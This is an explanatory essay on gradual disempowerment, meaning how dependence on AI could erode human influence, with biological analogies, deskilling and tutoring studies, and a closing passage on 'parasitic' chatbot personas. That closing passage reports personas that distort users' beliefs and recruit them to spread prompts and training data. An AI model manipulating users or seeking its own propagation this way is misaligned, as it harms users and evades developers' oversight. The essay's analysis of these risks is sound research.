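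An insurer that profits from dismissing its claims reviewers can spend some of that profit defending the decision. It might lobby against a law that would give customers the right to a human decision, and pay for advertisements about how slow and biased human reviewers were. If the law fails, the insurer's profits stay high and it has more to spend on the next campaign. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of process mutual reinforcement. Their historical example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes.

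They also argue that repairing one system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income to replace lost wages. People can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. It could quiet critics by threatening to stop their payments. The payments might still be the best policy, but they make it much more important that voters can control the government.

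Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, questions whether the economy, the state and culture would reinforce one another in ways that disempower people. All three serve people fairly well today, so they might just as easily help one another continue to do so. Voters who still had money could fund the newspapers and candidates they liked, and those candidates could protect the voters' money.

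The history of tobacco gives Davidson some support. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades, but governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most cigarette advertising, and far fewer people in rich countries now smoke. The doctors and legislators behind these changes did not depend on the tobacco industry. Regulation would have been much harder if the industry had supplied most of the government's revenue and employed most of its advisers, which is roughly the position AI companies could reach.

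### Living on dividends

Davidson's main economic objection is that people can live on what they own. The Belgian in the forum debate expected to live on dividends from his savings, with police to protect the savings and a vote to protect the police. Owners could use AI systems to manage their investments, so they wouldn't need to understand the new economy themselves.

Davidson adds two defences in case AI systems start earning wages. Since anyone could make more copies of a system, competition between copies would push their pay down towards the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them little to save. If they did save, governments could tax their income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

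Many people have no such savings. Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. As of 2022, 42% owned no shares. The poorer half of the population holds about half of its wealth in property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house would not become more productive just because robots could do all the work. The Belgian might live on his dividends, but a neighbour with a mortgage and no shares would have to rely on the government.

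Duvenaud, in his interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, doubted that even large owners would be secure. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned most of the land, had the best political connections and often knew the new entrepreneurs personally. Yet most of the new wealth went to other people. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) had already made this comparison and suggested an explanation. The aristocrats' wealth was in farmland, while the growth was in factories, canals and railways. They could have sold land to invest in industry, but it was hard to know which firms would succeed. Many industrialists also started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, so they never had to offer outsiders a share.

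Investors today can buy a fund that holds shares in hundreds of companies, an option that would have helped the aristocrats. But such funds usually leave out young private firms, where much of the growth may be. Trammell reports that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

Beren also argues that even a small leak of ownership to AI systems would eventually take most of the original owners' share. Suppose people start out owning the whole economy, and in each round of investment 1% of their share passes to AI systems, which keep and reinvest it. After *n* rounds people own 0.99^*n* of the economy, or about half after 69 rounds. If half their share leaks away each time, they own less than 1% after seven rounds. Faster growth makes each round shorter, so people would lose their share sooner. They could still get richer throughout if the economy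 grew faster than their share shrank.

The calculation is sound, but it assumes that the wealth leaks to AI systems. The wealth that aristocrats lost went to industrialists, who were also people. Davidson sees no competitive reason for a firm to let its AI system own anything, because the owner can leave the system to run the business unsupervised and still collect the profits. One participant pointed out in reply that in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in the leading private AI companies. Another observed that AI systems would face the same barrier, so the rules favour people who are already rich. The aristocrats' decline is good evidence that wealth can pass to a different group of people during a technological revolution, but much weaker evidence that it will pass from people to AI systems.

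That could change if the law let AI systems hold property. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a legal form for them called the A-corp, and considers the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. It answers that voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as it built up a record of trustworthy behaviour. Both remedies would work only if voters could still get such laws passed and enforced.

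People can also own a company without controlling it. Beren argues that shareholders already know far less about a firm than its managers do, and that someone with small stakes in a thousand firms has little reason to study any of them. If AI systems ran those firms faster than people could follow, shareholders might keep receiving dividends without being able to change anything the firms did.

### Kings who kept their titles

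Duvenaud's other historical example is the monarchy, in which a king who once held absolute power became a figurehead with very little room to act. A reply to Davidson's notes, apparently by Kulveit, applies the example to taxes. The British tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from offices that collected customs for the king in about the 13th century. At that time the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides what happens to the money. In the same way, a fund could belong to "the people" on paper while AI systems decided how to use it.

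Another participant objected that kings did not lose power gradually or peacefully. Parliament's supporters fought Charles I and beheaded him, and James II lost his throne after he too defied Parliament. France executed Louis XVI, and later British kings, knowing this, gave up their remaining powers when Parliament asked. On this reading, the closest parallel would be AI systems violently taking over some countries while the rest surrendered, which is a conventional takeover. A further reply was that medieval kings had never been as powerful as they claimed, because they depended on nobles who could remove them.

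Both objections are fair, and they make the monarchy a weaker example of power being lost unnoticed. But they also support the premise that people have influence because they are needed. Charles I had to recall Parliament in 1640 because he couldn't pay for a war without it, and its members used his need for money to demand concessions. If he'd had oil revenue or an automated army, he could have ignored them.

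Duvenaud says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep a small share of the machine economy forever. He thinks they might live in luxury for a long time. The danger would come when land or energy became scarce and others began to ask why a few unproductive people should have so much of it. He is arguing that people would be vulnerable, which is easier to defend than predicting that they would lose everything.

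### Whether voters could tax the machines

A democracy could respond by taxing AI and sharing the proceeds. In one way, this would be easier than redistribution is today. Trammell points out that governments now hesitate to tax high earners heavily because they want people to work hard and start businesses. That reason would disappear if people's work no longer mattered.

But collecting the tax could be harder, because owners can invest in another country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its taxes. The investor leaves the existing factories where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes nearly a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. If capital in an automated economy earned 100% a year, it would take less than a year. Robot factories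 also wouldn't need a skilled local workforce, so the owner could build them almost anywhere. Trammell thinks only international agreement could solve this problem, and that any country that refused to join might soon outgrow those that joined.

How much a government could collect would also depend on what it taxed. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) examines what Britain could raise if local firms paid foreign companies to use their AI. A tax on robots would raise some money, but competition would keep the profits from robots low. Ordinary corporation tax would raise almost nothing, because firms could deduct the AI fees from their taxable profits. Most of the lasting profit would be in those fees. Britain could tax it with a levy on AI revenue or by taxing the fees as they left the country.

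Davidson suggests that the state use AI taxes to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on the government providing it every year, and a later government would have to take away their property to end that income. They would still need courts and police to protect the property. One reply points out that this protection matters more without wages, because people who lose their savings can't earn more and may starve, like a pensioner who loses his pension.

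Duvenaud's political objection is that voters might elect a government that promised to protect them and find that it couldn't. Every party might campaign on keeping people in charge of important decisions, but the winner might then discover that doing so would make the country fall behind its rivals. He also expects conflict over public payments. When people earn their own living, a neighbour's success usually takes nothing from them, but if everyone lives on payments from a fixed state budget, more for one group means less for another. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of adults had no work and plenty of time to protest, governments would restrict protest to keep functioning.

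Trammell is more hopeful that democracy could last, because he thinks power can also come from the ability to cause damage. Workers who aren't needed might still be able to cause enough disruption to demand a say. He compares political influence to physical fitness, which people used to get from manual work and now get by going to the gym. Similarly, a society that could no longer rely on work to spread power would have to spread it deliberately. But a government with automated police could stop most disruption, and the kind it couldn't stop, such as an engineered virus, would endanger everyone.

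### What good advice could do

Davidson's political objection depends heavily on people having AI advisers. If researchers had solved alignment, every citizen could have a truthful AI system that read draft laws, explained which ones would harm that citizen and represented their interests in negotiations. Presidents and chief executives would have advisers at least as good.

Critics replied that leaders already ignore good advice. Presidents can consult almost anyone and still appoint people who flatter them, and they might choose AI systems that flatter them too. One reply to Davidson also argued that some leaders who understood the danger would still accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system take over afterwards, and that others would then have to make similar deals to keep up.

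If a government's AI systems served the state as an institution, ministers might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals, and why systems loyal to the state wouldn't pursue its official purposes, such as protecting its people. These questions make it hard to see how every human would lose power if alignment were solved. They give less reason to think ordinary citizens would keep power. Even if an adviser warns a nurse that a new law will take away her pension, she still needs some way to stop the law.

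### Evidence that would help to decide

Figures on how many people use AI would not settle the dispute because, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, a programmer who has AI write all her code may have gained power rather than lost it. It would be more useful to know whether people can still change their minds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A government could test this by running a tax office without its AI system for a week, or by ordering a change that the system had advised against and checking whether it happened.

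Davidson's economic objection depends on who receives the income from automation. It would look stronger if most households came to own shares that grew as fast as the AI companies, and if the law continued to prevent AI systems from keeping their earnings. It would look weaker if taxes on AI profits kept falling short because owners moved their investments abroad.

The claim that people's influence depends on being needed is harder to test, because no state has yet stopped needing its citizens. The closest evidence would come from democracies that replaced much of their income tax with revenue from AI. If they kept changing policy when voters objected, the comparison with oil states would be much weaker. Researchers would have to track reliance on human police and soldiers separately, since a government might stop needing taxpayers long before it stopped needing soldiers.

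### The 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 began an early test of whether voters can still influence AI policy. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, which suggests they thought voters cared about AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but whether voters can change policy depends on what the winners do in office.

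Any law passed by the new Congress, which takes office in January 2027, will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Duvenaud predicted that voters would elect people who promised to keep humans in charge, and that competition would then stop those politicians from keeping the promise. A law that made insurers restore human review, and that survived their complaints about foreign rivals, would be evidence against his prediction. It would not show what votes can do once people's work is not needed, because the Americans who voted in 2026 still did most of the country's work and paid most of its taxes.

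## How a convenience becomes a dependence

A law requiring insurers to restore human review would work only if enough people could still review claims, as they could in 2026. But an insurer that stops using people to review claims also stops training new reviewers. After some years it might be unable to manage without its AI system, even if the system had never decided claims better than people did.

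People can come to depend on something that brings them little benefit. Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, gives an everyday example. As Americans bought more bottled water, fewer of them used drinking fountains, so builders installed fewer and owners stopped maintaining the old ones. The 2015 plumbing code halved the number of fountains required in a building. A university in Florida built a football stadium with no fountains and sold bottled water there. Thirsty spectators needed the bottled water, though a fountain would have done just as well.

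Sullivan, a cell biologist, uses the fountains only as an illustration. He writes about animals and microbes that cannot live or breed without a partner. Biologists can remove the partner and see what happens, which is hard to do with a society and its technology.

### Losing an ability that others supply

*Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic microbe in the ocean, has almost no defence against hydrogen peroxide, which forms when sunlight acts on organic matter in seawater. Sterile seawater left in the sun for a few hours collects enough peroxide to kill a pure culture. *Prochlorococcus* survives in the ocean because other microbes destroy the peroxide that enters their own cells, which also lowers the level in the water around them. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* calls these microbes "passive helpers" rather than cooperators.

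*The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) argues that the ancestors of *Prochlorococcus* had an enzyme that destroyed peroxide, called catalase-peroxidase, and that natural selection removed it. The hypothesis is named after the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, which somebody has to end up with, though each player does better if it is somebody else.

The enzyme contains a lot of iron, which is scarce in much of the ocean. A cell without the enzyme needs about 0.2% less iron, and Morris and colleagues assume that it therefore grows about 0.2% faster. They calculate that if the cells double once a day, a mutant with even this small advantage could make up 99% of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in less than 125 years.

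The loss spreads only if the saving is greater than the cost of relying on others. For a cell that would die without help, the simplest version of the model gives the cost as

*C* = 1 − *k*/*k*_M

Here *k* is the rate at which the neighbours remove peroxide for the cell, and *k*_M is the rate it needs to grow at full speed. If the neighbours provide 99.9% of what it needs, a cell that gives up the enzyme loses 0.1% and gains 0.2%, so cells without the enzyme spread. They don't spread if the neighbours provide only 99%, because the loss is then 1%. The process therefore stops before the protection disappears from the ocean, because cells without the enzyme lose their advantage once too few others are removing peroxide.

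Laboratory work broadly supports the hypothesis. *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis* (2024) notes that researchers have since seen such dependence evolve in experiments. However, *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* (2026) found that *E. coli* mutants that could not make their own amino acids had an advantage only when the researchers added amino acids or when normal cells nearby leaked enough of them. The study combined images of single cells with a mathematical model.

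*Polyergus* ants have lost the ability to feed themselves and raise their own young. Their workers raid the nests of *Formica* ants and carry home the pupae. The *Formica* workers that emerge gather food, feed the raiders and raise the raiders' young. In 1810 the Swiss naturalist Pierre Huber described shutting up 30 *Polyergus* ants with plenty of food and their own larvae, but no *Formica* workers. The ants did no work and could not feed themselves, and many starved. Huber then added a single *Formica* worker, which fed the survivors and began to look after the larvae.

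*Polyergus* ants capture workers of other species and are helpless without them. The captured workers can still forage and raise young, but their captors starve beside a supply of food if no worker feeds them. This is a reason to doubt that people will stay in charge of AI just because it serves them. But *Polyergus* has depended on captured workers for a very long time without becoming subordinate to them, partly because the captives leave no descendants in the nest and only raids can replace them. People who could do nothing without AI might be in a similar position if they kept control of the factories and power stations that AI needs.

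### Needing an infection that gave nothing

Depending on partners saves *Prochlorococcus* a little iron and gives *Polyergus* free labour. The amoebae in Kwang Jeon's laboratory also became dependent, but apparently gained nothing. In the 1960s bacteria infected one of his strains and killed most of it. The survivors' descendants each carry about 42,000 of the bacteria and die without them. When Jeon infected uninfected amoebae, they too came to need the bacteria within 18 months, or about 200 cell generations.

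Jeon could remove the bacteria by keeping the amoebae at about 27°C. Amoebae that had never had the infection grew well at that temperature, but the dependent strain died within two weeks. *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes* (Lorch and Jeon, 1980) found that injecting new bacteria could save such amoebae at first, but that the damage was irreversible if the injection came too late.

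The experiments showed that the amoebae need the bacteria, but not what they need them for. Earlier measurements had already ruled out Sullivan's explanation, which is that the bacteria switch off the amoeba's gene for an essential enzyme and then supply the enzyme themselves. The bacteria do switch off the gene, but the amoeba has a second gene for the same enzyme and uses that instead. The enzyme was just as active after the bacteria had gone, and adding its product to the water did not keep the amoebae alive. The dependent strain also copes worse with starvation, overfeeding and heat than the strain it came from, so a hidden benefit seems unlikely.

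A similar dependence exists in *Asobara tabida*, a wasp whose young develop inside fruit-fly larvae. It carries *Wolbachia*, bacteria that live inside the cells of many insects and pass from mother to offspring. *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp* (2001) reports that every wasp tested from 13 populations carried the bacteria. Females treated with antibiotics to remove the bacteria produced no mature eggs, but their size and movement were normal, and treated males were fertile. The drug itself was probably not the cause, because a closely related wasp species that carries no *Wolbachia* still produced eggs after the same treatment.

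Each wasp carries three strains of the bacteria. In *Intra-individual coexistence of a Wolbachia strain required for host oogenesis*, Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2004) used low doses of antibiotic to breed lines of wasps with different combinations of strains. Infected females had about 250 eggs each, and 78 females with no bacteria had none. Egg production depended on a single strain. Wasps with only this strain produced as many eggs as wasps with all three, and every female that lacked it was sterile.

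The wasp's ancestors must have made eggs without help, so Dedeine and colleagues considered how the need could have arisen. The bacteria might have done part of the work of making eggs, so the wasp's own gene for that part could decay. Or they might have disturbed egg production, and the wasp's genes might have changed to compensate, so that removing the bacteria now upsets the balance. Or infected mothers might leave a poison in all their eggs, and only daughters who inherit the bacteria get the antidote. The wasp could evolve resistance to a poison, but if its own genes have changed to rely on the bacteria, the dependence is probably permanent.

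Pannebakker, Loppin and colleagues (2007), in *Parasitic inhibition of cell death facilitates symbiosis*, found that *Wolbachia* affects how the wasp's body kills off its own cells, a process that disease-causing microbes often interfere with. This fits the idea that the wasp adjusted to a disturbance, although it doesn't rule out the others. The dependence also varies between populations. According to *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis*, wasps from a French population make no eggs without the bacteria, while wasps from a Canadian one make a few, which abort.

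Dedeine and colleagues could not rule out that the essential strain was useful at first, perhaps by increasing the number of eggs. But *Wolbachia* can spread without being useful. When a male carrying either of the other two strains mated with a female without it, about 78% of their daughters died. Females who carried the strain lost no daughters in this way, so they left more descendants. Those two strains can therefore spread by harming wasps that don't have them, and the essential strain may have spread with them.

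### How people could come to need AI

The microbe's loss of catalase-peroxidase suggests that people will lose skills that AI reliably supplies. An underwriter who no longer assesses risks gets worse at it, and her employer sees no reason to train a successor. The microbe gained so little from losing the enzyme that the loss was worthwhile only when help was almost perfect. A firm that saves most of the cost of a task, however, has reason to give up the skill even if the AI system sometimes fails.

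In the ocean, the process stops when too few cells are left to remove the peroxide. AI may have no such limit, because one company can sell it to every insurer in the country without running short. A high price might limit dependence instead, but a seller is freest to raise its price after its customers have forgotten how to do the work, when it is too late for the price to prevent that.

The amoebae and the wasps, by contrast, suggest that people could come to need AI that never helped them much. Suppose an insurer replaces its two hundred claims reviewers with a system that is no better than they were. The system reads claims as data, so the insurer stops asking customers for a written account of what happened. It also moves to a smaller office and promises decisions within an hour. Each of these changes makes sense once the system is in place. Five years later, the insurer could hire back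 all the reviewers and still be unable to return to the old way of working, because they would have no written accounts to read, too little office space, and only an hour to decide each claim.

AI could also spread by making life harder for people who don't use it. If most job applicants use it to send hundreds of applications each, employers can't read them all, and a person who writes five careful letters is less likely to be noticed than before. She then needs AI to regain her earlier chances. The number of jobs hasn't changed, so applicants as a group have gained nothing.

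Dependence on AI is less serious in one person or organisation than in a whole civilisation. If a doctor can't find growths in a scan without AI, she can retrain or a colleague can take over. If nobody at her hospital can do it, the hospital can hire someone from elsewhere. A whole civilisation depends on the system only if no hospital has such doctors and nobody is left to teach new ones. Most people today can't grow their own food, but this is tolerable because plenty of farmers can. An organisation can also depend on AI even when all its staff can work without it, for example if it has ten excellent reviewers and enough work for two hundred.

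Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* compares AI with the urban freeways that American governments drove through city neighbourhoods. Federal money is available to remove the worst of these freeways, but removal is still difficult because so many people now rely on them. The paper argues that lawmakers will find AI equally hard to get rid of. Such a dependence can bind even people who opposed the original choice, since residents who lost their homes to a freeway may have had to drive on it to get to work. It makes removal expensive, but a city willing to pay can sometimes undo it.

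Biology is a poor guide to how fast people would become dependent, or how permanent the dependence would be. The amoebae took about 200 generations to become dependent, which for people would be roughly 5,000 years. People can lose a skill within months, but they keep the genes that let them learn it. A *Polyergus* ant can't be taught to feed itself, but a child whose parents never learned arithmetic can learn it from a book or from anyone who still knows it. Skills are therefore lost much faster than genes and are much easier to recover, as long as teachers or good records survive and there is time to train people before the skill is needed.

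### Doctors who stopped using AI for a day

A study of colonoscopies in Poland offers some of the most direct evidence that people lose skills when they work with AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals judge doctors partly by how often they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. The doctors used the system for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare their unaided work in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

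Before the AI system was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. If AI caused the whole difference, the doctors missed an adenoma in about one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier.

Exposure to AI may not have caused the whole difference. The patients differed between the two periods, and the researchers did not randomly choose which doctors would be exposed to AI. Even when the doctors used the system, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found before they had it. Either the doctors had become so much less attentive that AI could not make up for it, or something else had changed, such as the patients' health or the doctors' workload. The study also ended too soon to show whether the doctors would have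 recovered if they had gone back to working alone.

### Three AI tutors and a maths exam

Relying on AI may cause a doctor to lose a skill and may prevent a student from ever acquiring one. Randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had opposite results. In Sierra Leone, Google DeepMind found that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student past about 10% of the others. The strongest students gained most. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course in the classes of 30 instructors at an American university. They found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down past about 14% of the others.

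In a third trial, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away*, 18 middle schools in Tennessee used the Khan Academy teaching programme with an AI tutor added. Students seldom used the tutor, and they made small gains, similar to those from the programme alone.

These trials differed in too many ways to show why their results conflict, but an earlier experiment suggests that the tutor's design matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students maths problems to practise on. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse than them in a later exam taken without AI. A third group used a chatbot that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers. These students did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had practised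 without AI. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have missed the harm from the ordinary chatbot.

### Letting the assistant decide

People can also hand over their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and two universities, used an AI system to classify 1.5 million conversations between the public and Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers looked for exchanges that might leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. In some of these exchanges, people asked for the exact words of a message to a partner or relative and apparently sent it unchanged.

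Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, one in 2,100 their value judgements and one in 6,000 their actions. But at those rates, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have more than 75,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates were higher when people talked about relationships and other personal matters, and they had risen over time. People also tended to rate the riskier conversations more favourably, so a company that trained its assistant to earn good ratings might make the problem worse.

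The classifier's only input was the conversations, and most of them did not show what people did afterwards. The conversations also did not show whether someone who asked for a script had lost the ability to write the message or was just having a bad day.

### Papers that their authors can't explain

Mathematicians and computer scientists are beginning to face this problem in their own work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced experimental rules for 2027. Its committee explained the rules in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), writing that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but they can submit no more than five papers each, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining it. In November 2026 the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions, compared with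 about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

That number doesn't measure how many authors understood their papers, and some of the increase may be good work that would otherwise have taken years. The video gives researchers a reason to keep a skill that the competition for publications no longer requires, though they can still delegate. An insurer could do something similar by having its reviewers decide a few claims each week without seeing the system's answer.

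None of this research has measured whether people could go back to managing without AI. The Polish doctors lost some skill at most, the students had lessons that went well or badly, and the people talking to Claude could stop at any time. To find out whether a hospital depends on AI in the way that Jeon's amoebae depend on bacteria, someone would have to switch the system off for several months, count the growths that doctors missed, and see how long the doctors took to return to their earlier detection rate of 28.4%.

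## What a parasite is, and whether AI could be one

Biologists distinguish parasites from mutualists by their effects on fitness, an organism's expected success in leaving descendants. A parasite raises its own fitness and lowers its host's, while mutualists raise each other's. Jeon's amoebae could not live without their bacteria, but that dependence alone does not make the bacteria parasites or mutualists. People who call AI a parasite usually mean, more loosely, that it takes more from people than it gives them. An AI could be a parasite in one sense but not the other.

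Biologists classify a relationship by comparing hosts that have the partner with similar hosts that don't. Many plants carry fungi on their roots that supply phosphorus from the soil and take sugar in return. Suppose that in poor soil a plant with the fungus leaves 120 seeds and a plant without it leaves 100, so the fungus is a mutualist. If a farmer then spreads phosphorus fertiliser, the plants can get enough phosphorus through their own roots, but the fungus still takes sugar. Now plants with the fungus leave 140 seeds and plants without it leave 150. The fungus has become a parasite, even though neither species has changed and both groups of plants leave more seeds than before.

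These figures are invented, but botanists have seen the same reversal in real plants. They therefore describe a continuum from mutualism to parasitism, and a relationship can move either way along it as conditions change.

The comparison is harder once the host has become dependent. Jeon's bacteria look like mutualists if we compare the infected amoebae with ones that have lost the bacteria, but like parasites if we compare the infected amoebae with the hardier strain they came from. Similarly, an insurer that can no longer decide claims without its AI system is better off keeping it, but may be worse off than if it had never bought the system.

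### How parasites exploit their hosts

Head lice take resources directly from their hosts. Several times a day, a louse climbs down a hair to the scalp, pierces the skin and drinks blood. The female glues her eggs to hairs close to the skin, where they stay warm until they hatch. Lice reach new hosts mainly when two heads touch, and a louse that falls off soon dies. The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks use this example in an article republished by ZME Science, and note that lice make people itch and give them nothing in return.

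The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* steers its host's behaviour. A spore lands on a carpenter ant and bores through its outer shell, and the fungus multiplies inside. The ant behaves normally at first, but later it leaves its nestmates' trails, has convulsions that make it fall from the trees, and wanders near the forest floor. In a forest in Thailand, David Hughes and his colleagues found that infected ants climbed about 25 centimetres up a small plant and, around noon, bit into a vein on the underside of a leaf. The ant's jaw muscles waste away, so it stays locked in place when it dies. The fungus then grows a stalk out of the back of the ant's head and drops spores where other ants will walk.

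Fungi that happened to make ants climb and bite left more spores than fungi that didn't, so the manipulation evolved without any planning. The fungus may not need to enter the ant's brain. When Maridel Fredericksen and her colleagues examined infected ants in 2017, they found fungal cells throughout the muscles but none in the brain, though chemicals from the fungus could still have affected the brain.

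Cuckoos exploit signals that usually help host birds raise their own young. A female cuckoo waits until a reed warbler leaves its nest, then removes one egg and lays a similar-looking one in its place. The cuckoo chick usually hatches first. While still blind and naked, it pushes the warbler's eggs over the edge with its back. Warblers judge how much food to bring partly by the begging they hear, and a single cuckoo chick calls as rapidly as a whole brood of warbler chicks. The warblers feed it for several weeks and raise none of their own young from that nest.

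Some ants exploit whole colonies in this way. *Tetramorium inquilinum*, a rare Alpine ant, has no workers. Its queens cling to the back of another species' queen, and the host's workers feed them. Ants recognise nestmates largely by smell, and the host's workers do not treat these queens as strangers. Unlike *Polyergus*, which has to raid other nests for its labour, *Tetramorium inquilinum* lives in a colony that carries on with its usual work.

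*Ophiocordyceps* and the cuckoo are closer comparisons for a chatbot than parasites that feed on blood. A machine might steer what people do, as the fungus steers ants. It might also produce signals such as affection or distress that people respond to as they would to another person, much as host birds respond to a cuckoo chick's begging by feeding it.

### Fitness, copies and children

To apply the biological definition to AI, we need to know what gets copied, whether contact with people leads to more copies, and whether those people leave fewer descendants.

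The copy could be a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a product's design, or a cultural variant, meaning an idea, practice or style that passes from mind to mind or from machine to machine. One of these can thrive while another disappears. For example, a company might retire a model while its users recreate its manner of speaking in a competitor's model.

Machines need people to copy them, but they could still have fitness. Samuel Butler addressed this objection in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. The inhabitants were persuaded to do so by a treatise whose writer points out that red clover cannot reproduce without bumblebees, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system.

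The harm to people is harder to fit to the definition, because people who worry about AI talk about lost sleep, false beliefs and lost influence rather than having fewer children. Contraceptive pills lower the biological fitness of the women who take them, yet most of those women are glad to have them. One reader of Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (2026), an essay on chatbots, took the biological test literally and proposed asking whether people who befriend an AI end up with more grandchildren. That would take decades to find out, and someone with no grandchildren might still have had a better life because of the friendship. Whether AI is a parasite in the biological sense is therefore a separate question from whether it makes people's lives worse.

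### Smartphones

Brown and Brooks argue that smartphones began as mutualists and have become parasites, at least some of the time. People gained maps, messages and information, but some of the most popular apps now serve their makers and advertisers better than they serve users. The apps nudge people to keep scrolling, and companies use records of what people view to hold their attention longer. Users suffer poor sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders as a result.

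Some hosts punish partners that cheat, as larger fish do with the cleaner wrasse. This small fish eats parasites and dead skin off larger fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Sometimes it cheats by nipping the larger fish, which may chase it away or stop coming back. Biologists call this policing, and it works only if the host can detect the cheating and respond to it.

Phone users often can't do either. Companies don't advertise the features that make an app hard to put down, and someone who wants to give up her phone may still need it for banking and government services. Brown and Brooks conclude that individuals cannot restore the balance alone. They point to Australia's ban on social media for children as an example of collective action that might restore it.

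Their case is weak biologically because every cost they list is to welfare, not fitness. A person who uses a phone to manage diabetes, one of their own examples, may live longer and have more children because of it. The argument about policing doesn't depend on fitness, though. It applies wherever one side can gain by cheating the other, as the insurer in the opening example can. If an AI system wrongly refuses a customer's claim, she may never find out about the mistake. If every insurer uses the same system, she can't punish hers by switching to another.

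### Feeding on information

Chatbots might also seem to feed on what people tell them. One way to study this is to model a person, a chatbot and the person's surroundings as three players in a game, where each move depends on earlier moves and partly on chance. A quantity called transfer entropy then measures how much the chatbot's past moves help to predict the person's next one, beyond what her own past already reveals:

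*T* = *H*(next move, given her past) − *H*(next move, given her past and the chatbot's)

Here *H* is entropy, the remaining uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose knowing a woman's earlier questions leaves eight equally likely topics for her next one, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. If also knowing the chatbot's last reply leaves only two equally likely topics, or 1 bit, the transfer entropy from the chatbot to her is 2 bits. The same calculation in the other direction measures how much the chatbot's replies depend on her.

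A large flow of information from the woman to the chatbot would not in itself make the chatbot a parasite. A louse's host loses the blood that the louse drinks, but someone who tells a chatbot about her divorce still knows about it afterwards. She loses only if somebody uses the information against her, for example to sell her things she doesn't need. Patients also give their doctors a lot of information, which doctors use to help them. Transfer entropy can show who influences whom, but to identify a parasite, the model would also need to include what each player gains and loses.

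### Personas that recruit their users

A stranger case began in the spring of 2025, when some chatbots seemed to be using people to spread themselves. The researcher Adele Lopez investigated by reading hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and describes a typical sequence in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025).

In early April, a user of OpenAI's GPT-4o reports that the AI has "awakened" and taken a name. Over the following weeks, posts about the AI replace posts about the user's earlier interests, and the AI writes most of the new ones. The pair may then begin a project. Some pairs post "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Some create "spores", collections of text for rebuilding a particular persona in another model. Others publish manifestos about consciousness and a mystical "Spiral", often hoping that companies will train future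 models on them.

Lopez's later CivAI article, *Parasitic AI*, says about 30% of the cases led to a project of some kind. Lopez was unsure how many cases there were but estimated about 10,000 at one point in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026).

Lopez calls a persona a parasite only if it harms its user, and thinks most do, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. A commenter objected that many of these users may be kind people who post a persona's messages because they believe it is suffering and needs their help. The commenter argued that this would be misguided altruism, whereas hosts don't usually help their parasites by choice. Lopez replied that the users' motives make no difference, since an ant infected with *Ophiocordyceps* might feel happy and excited too.

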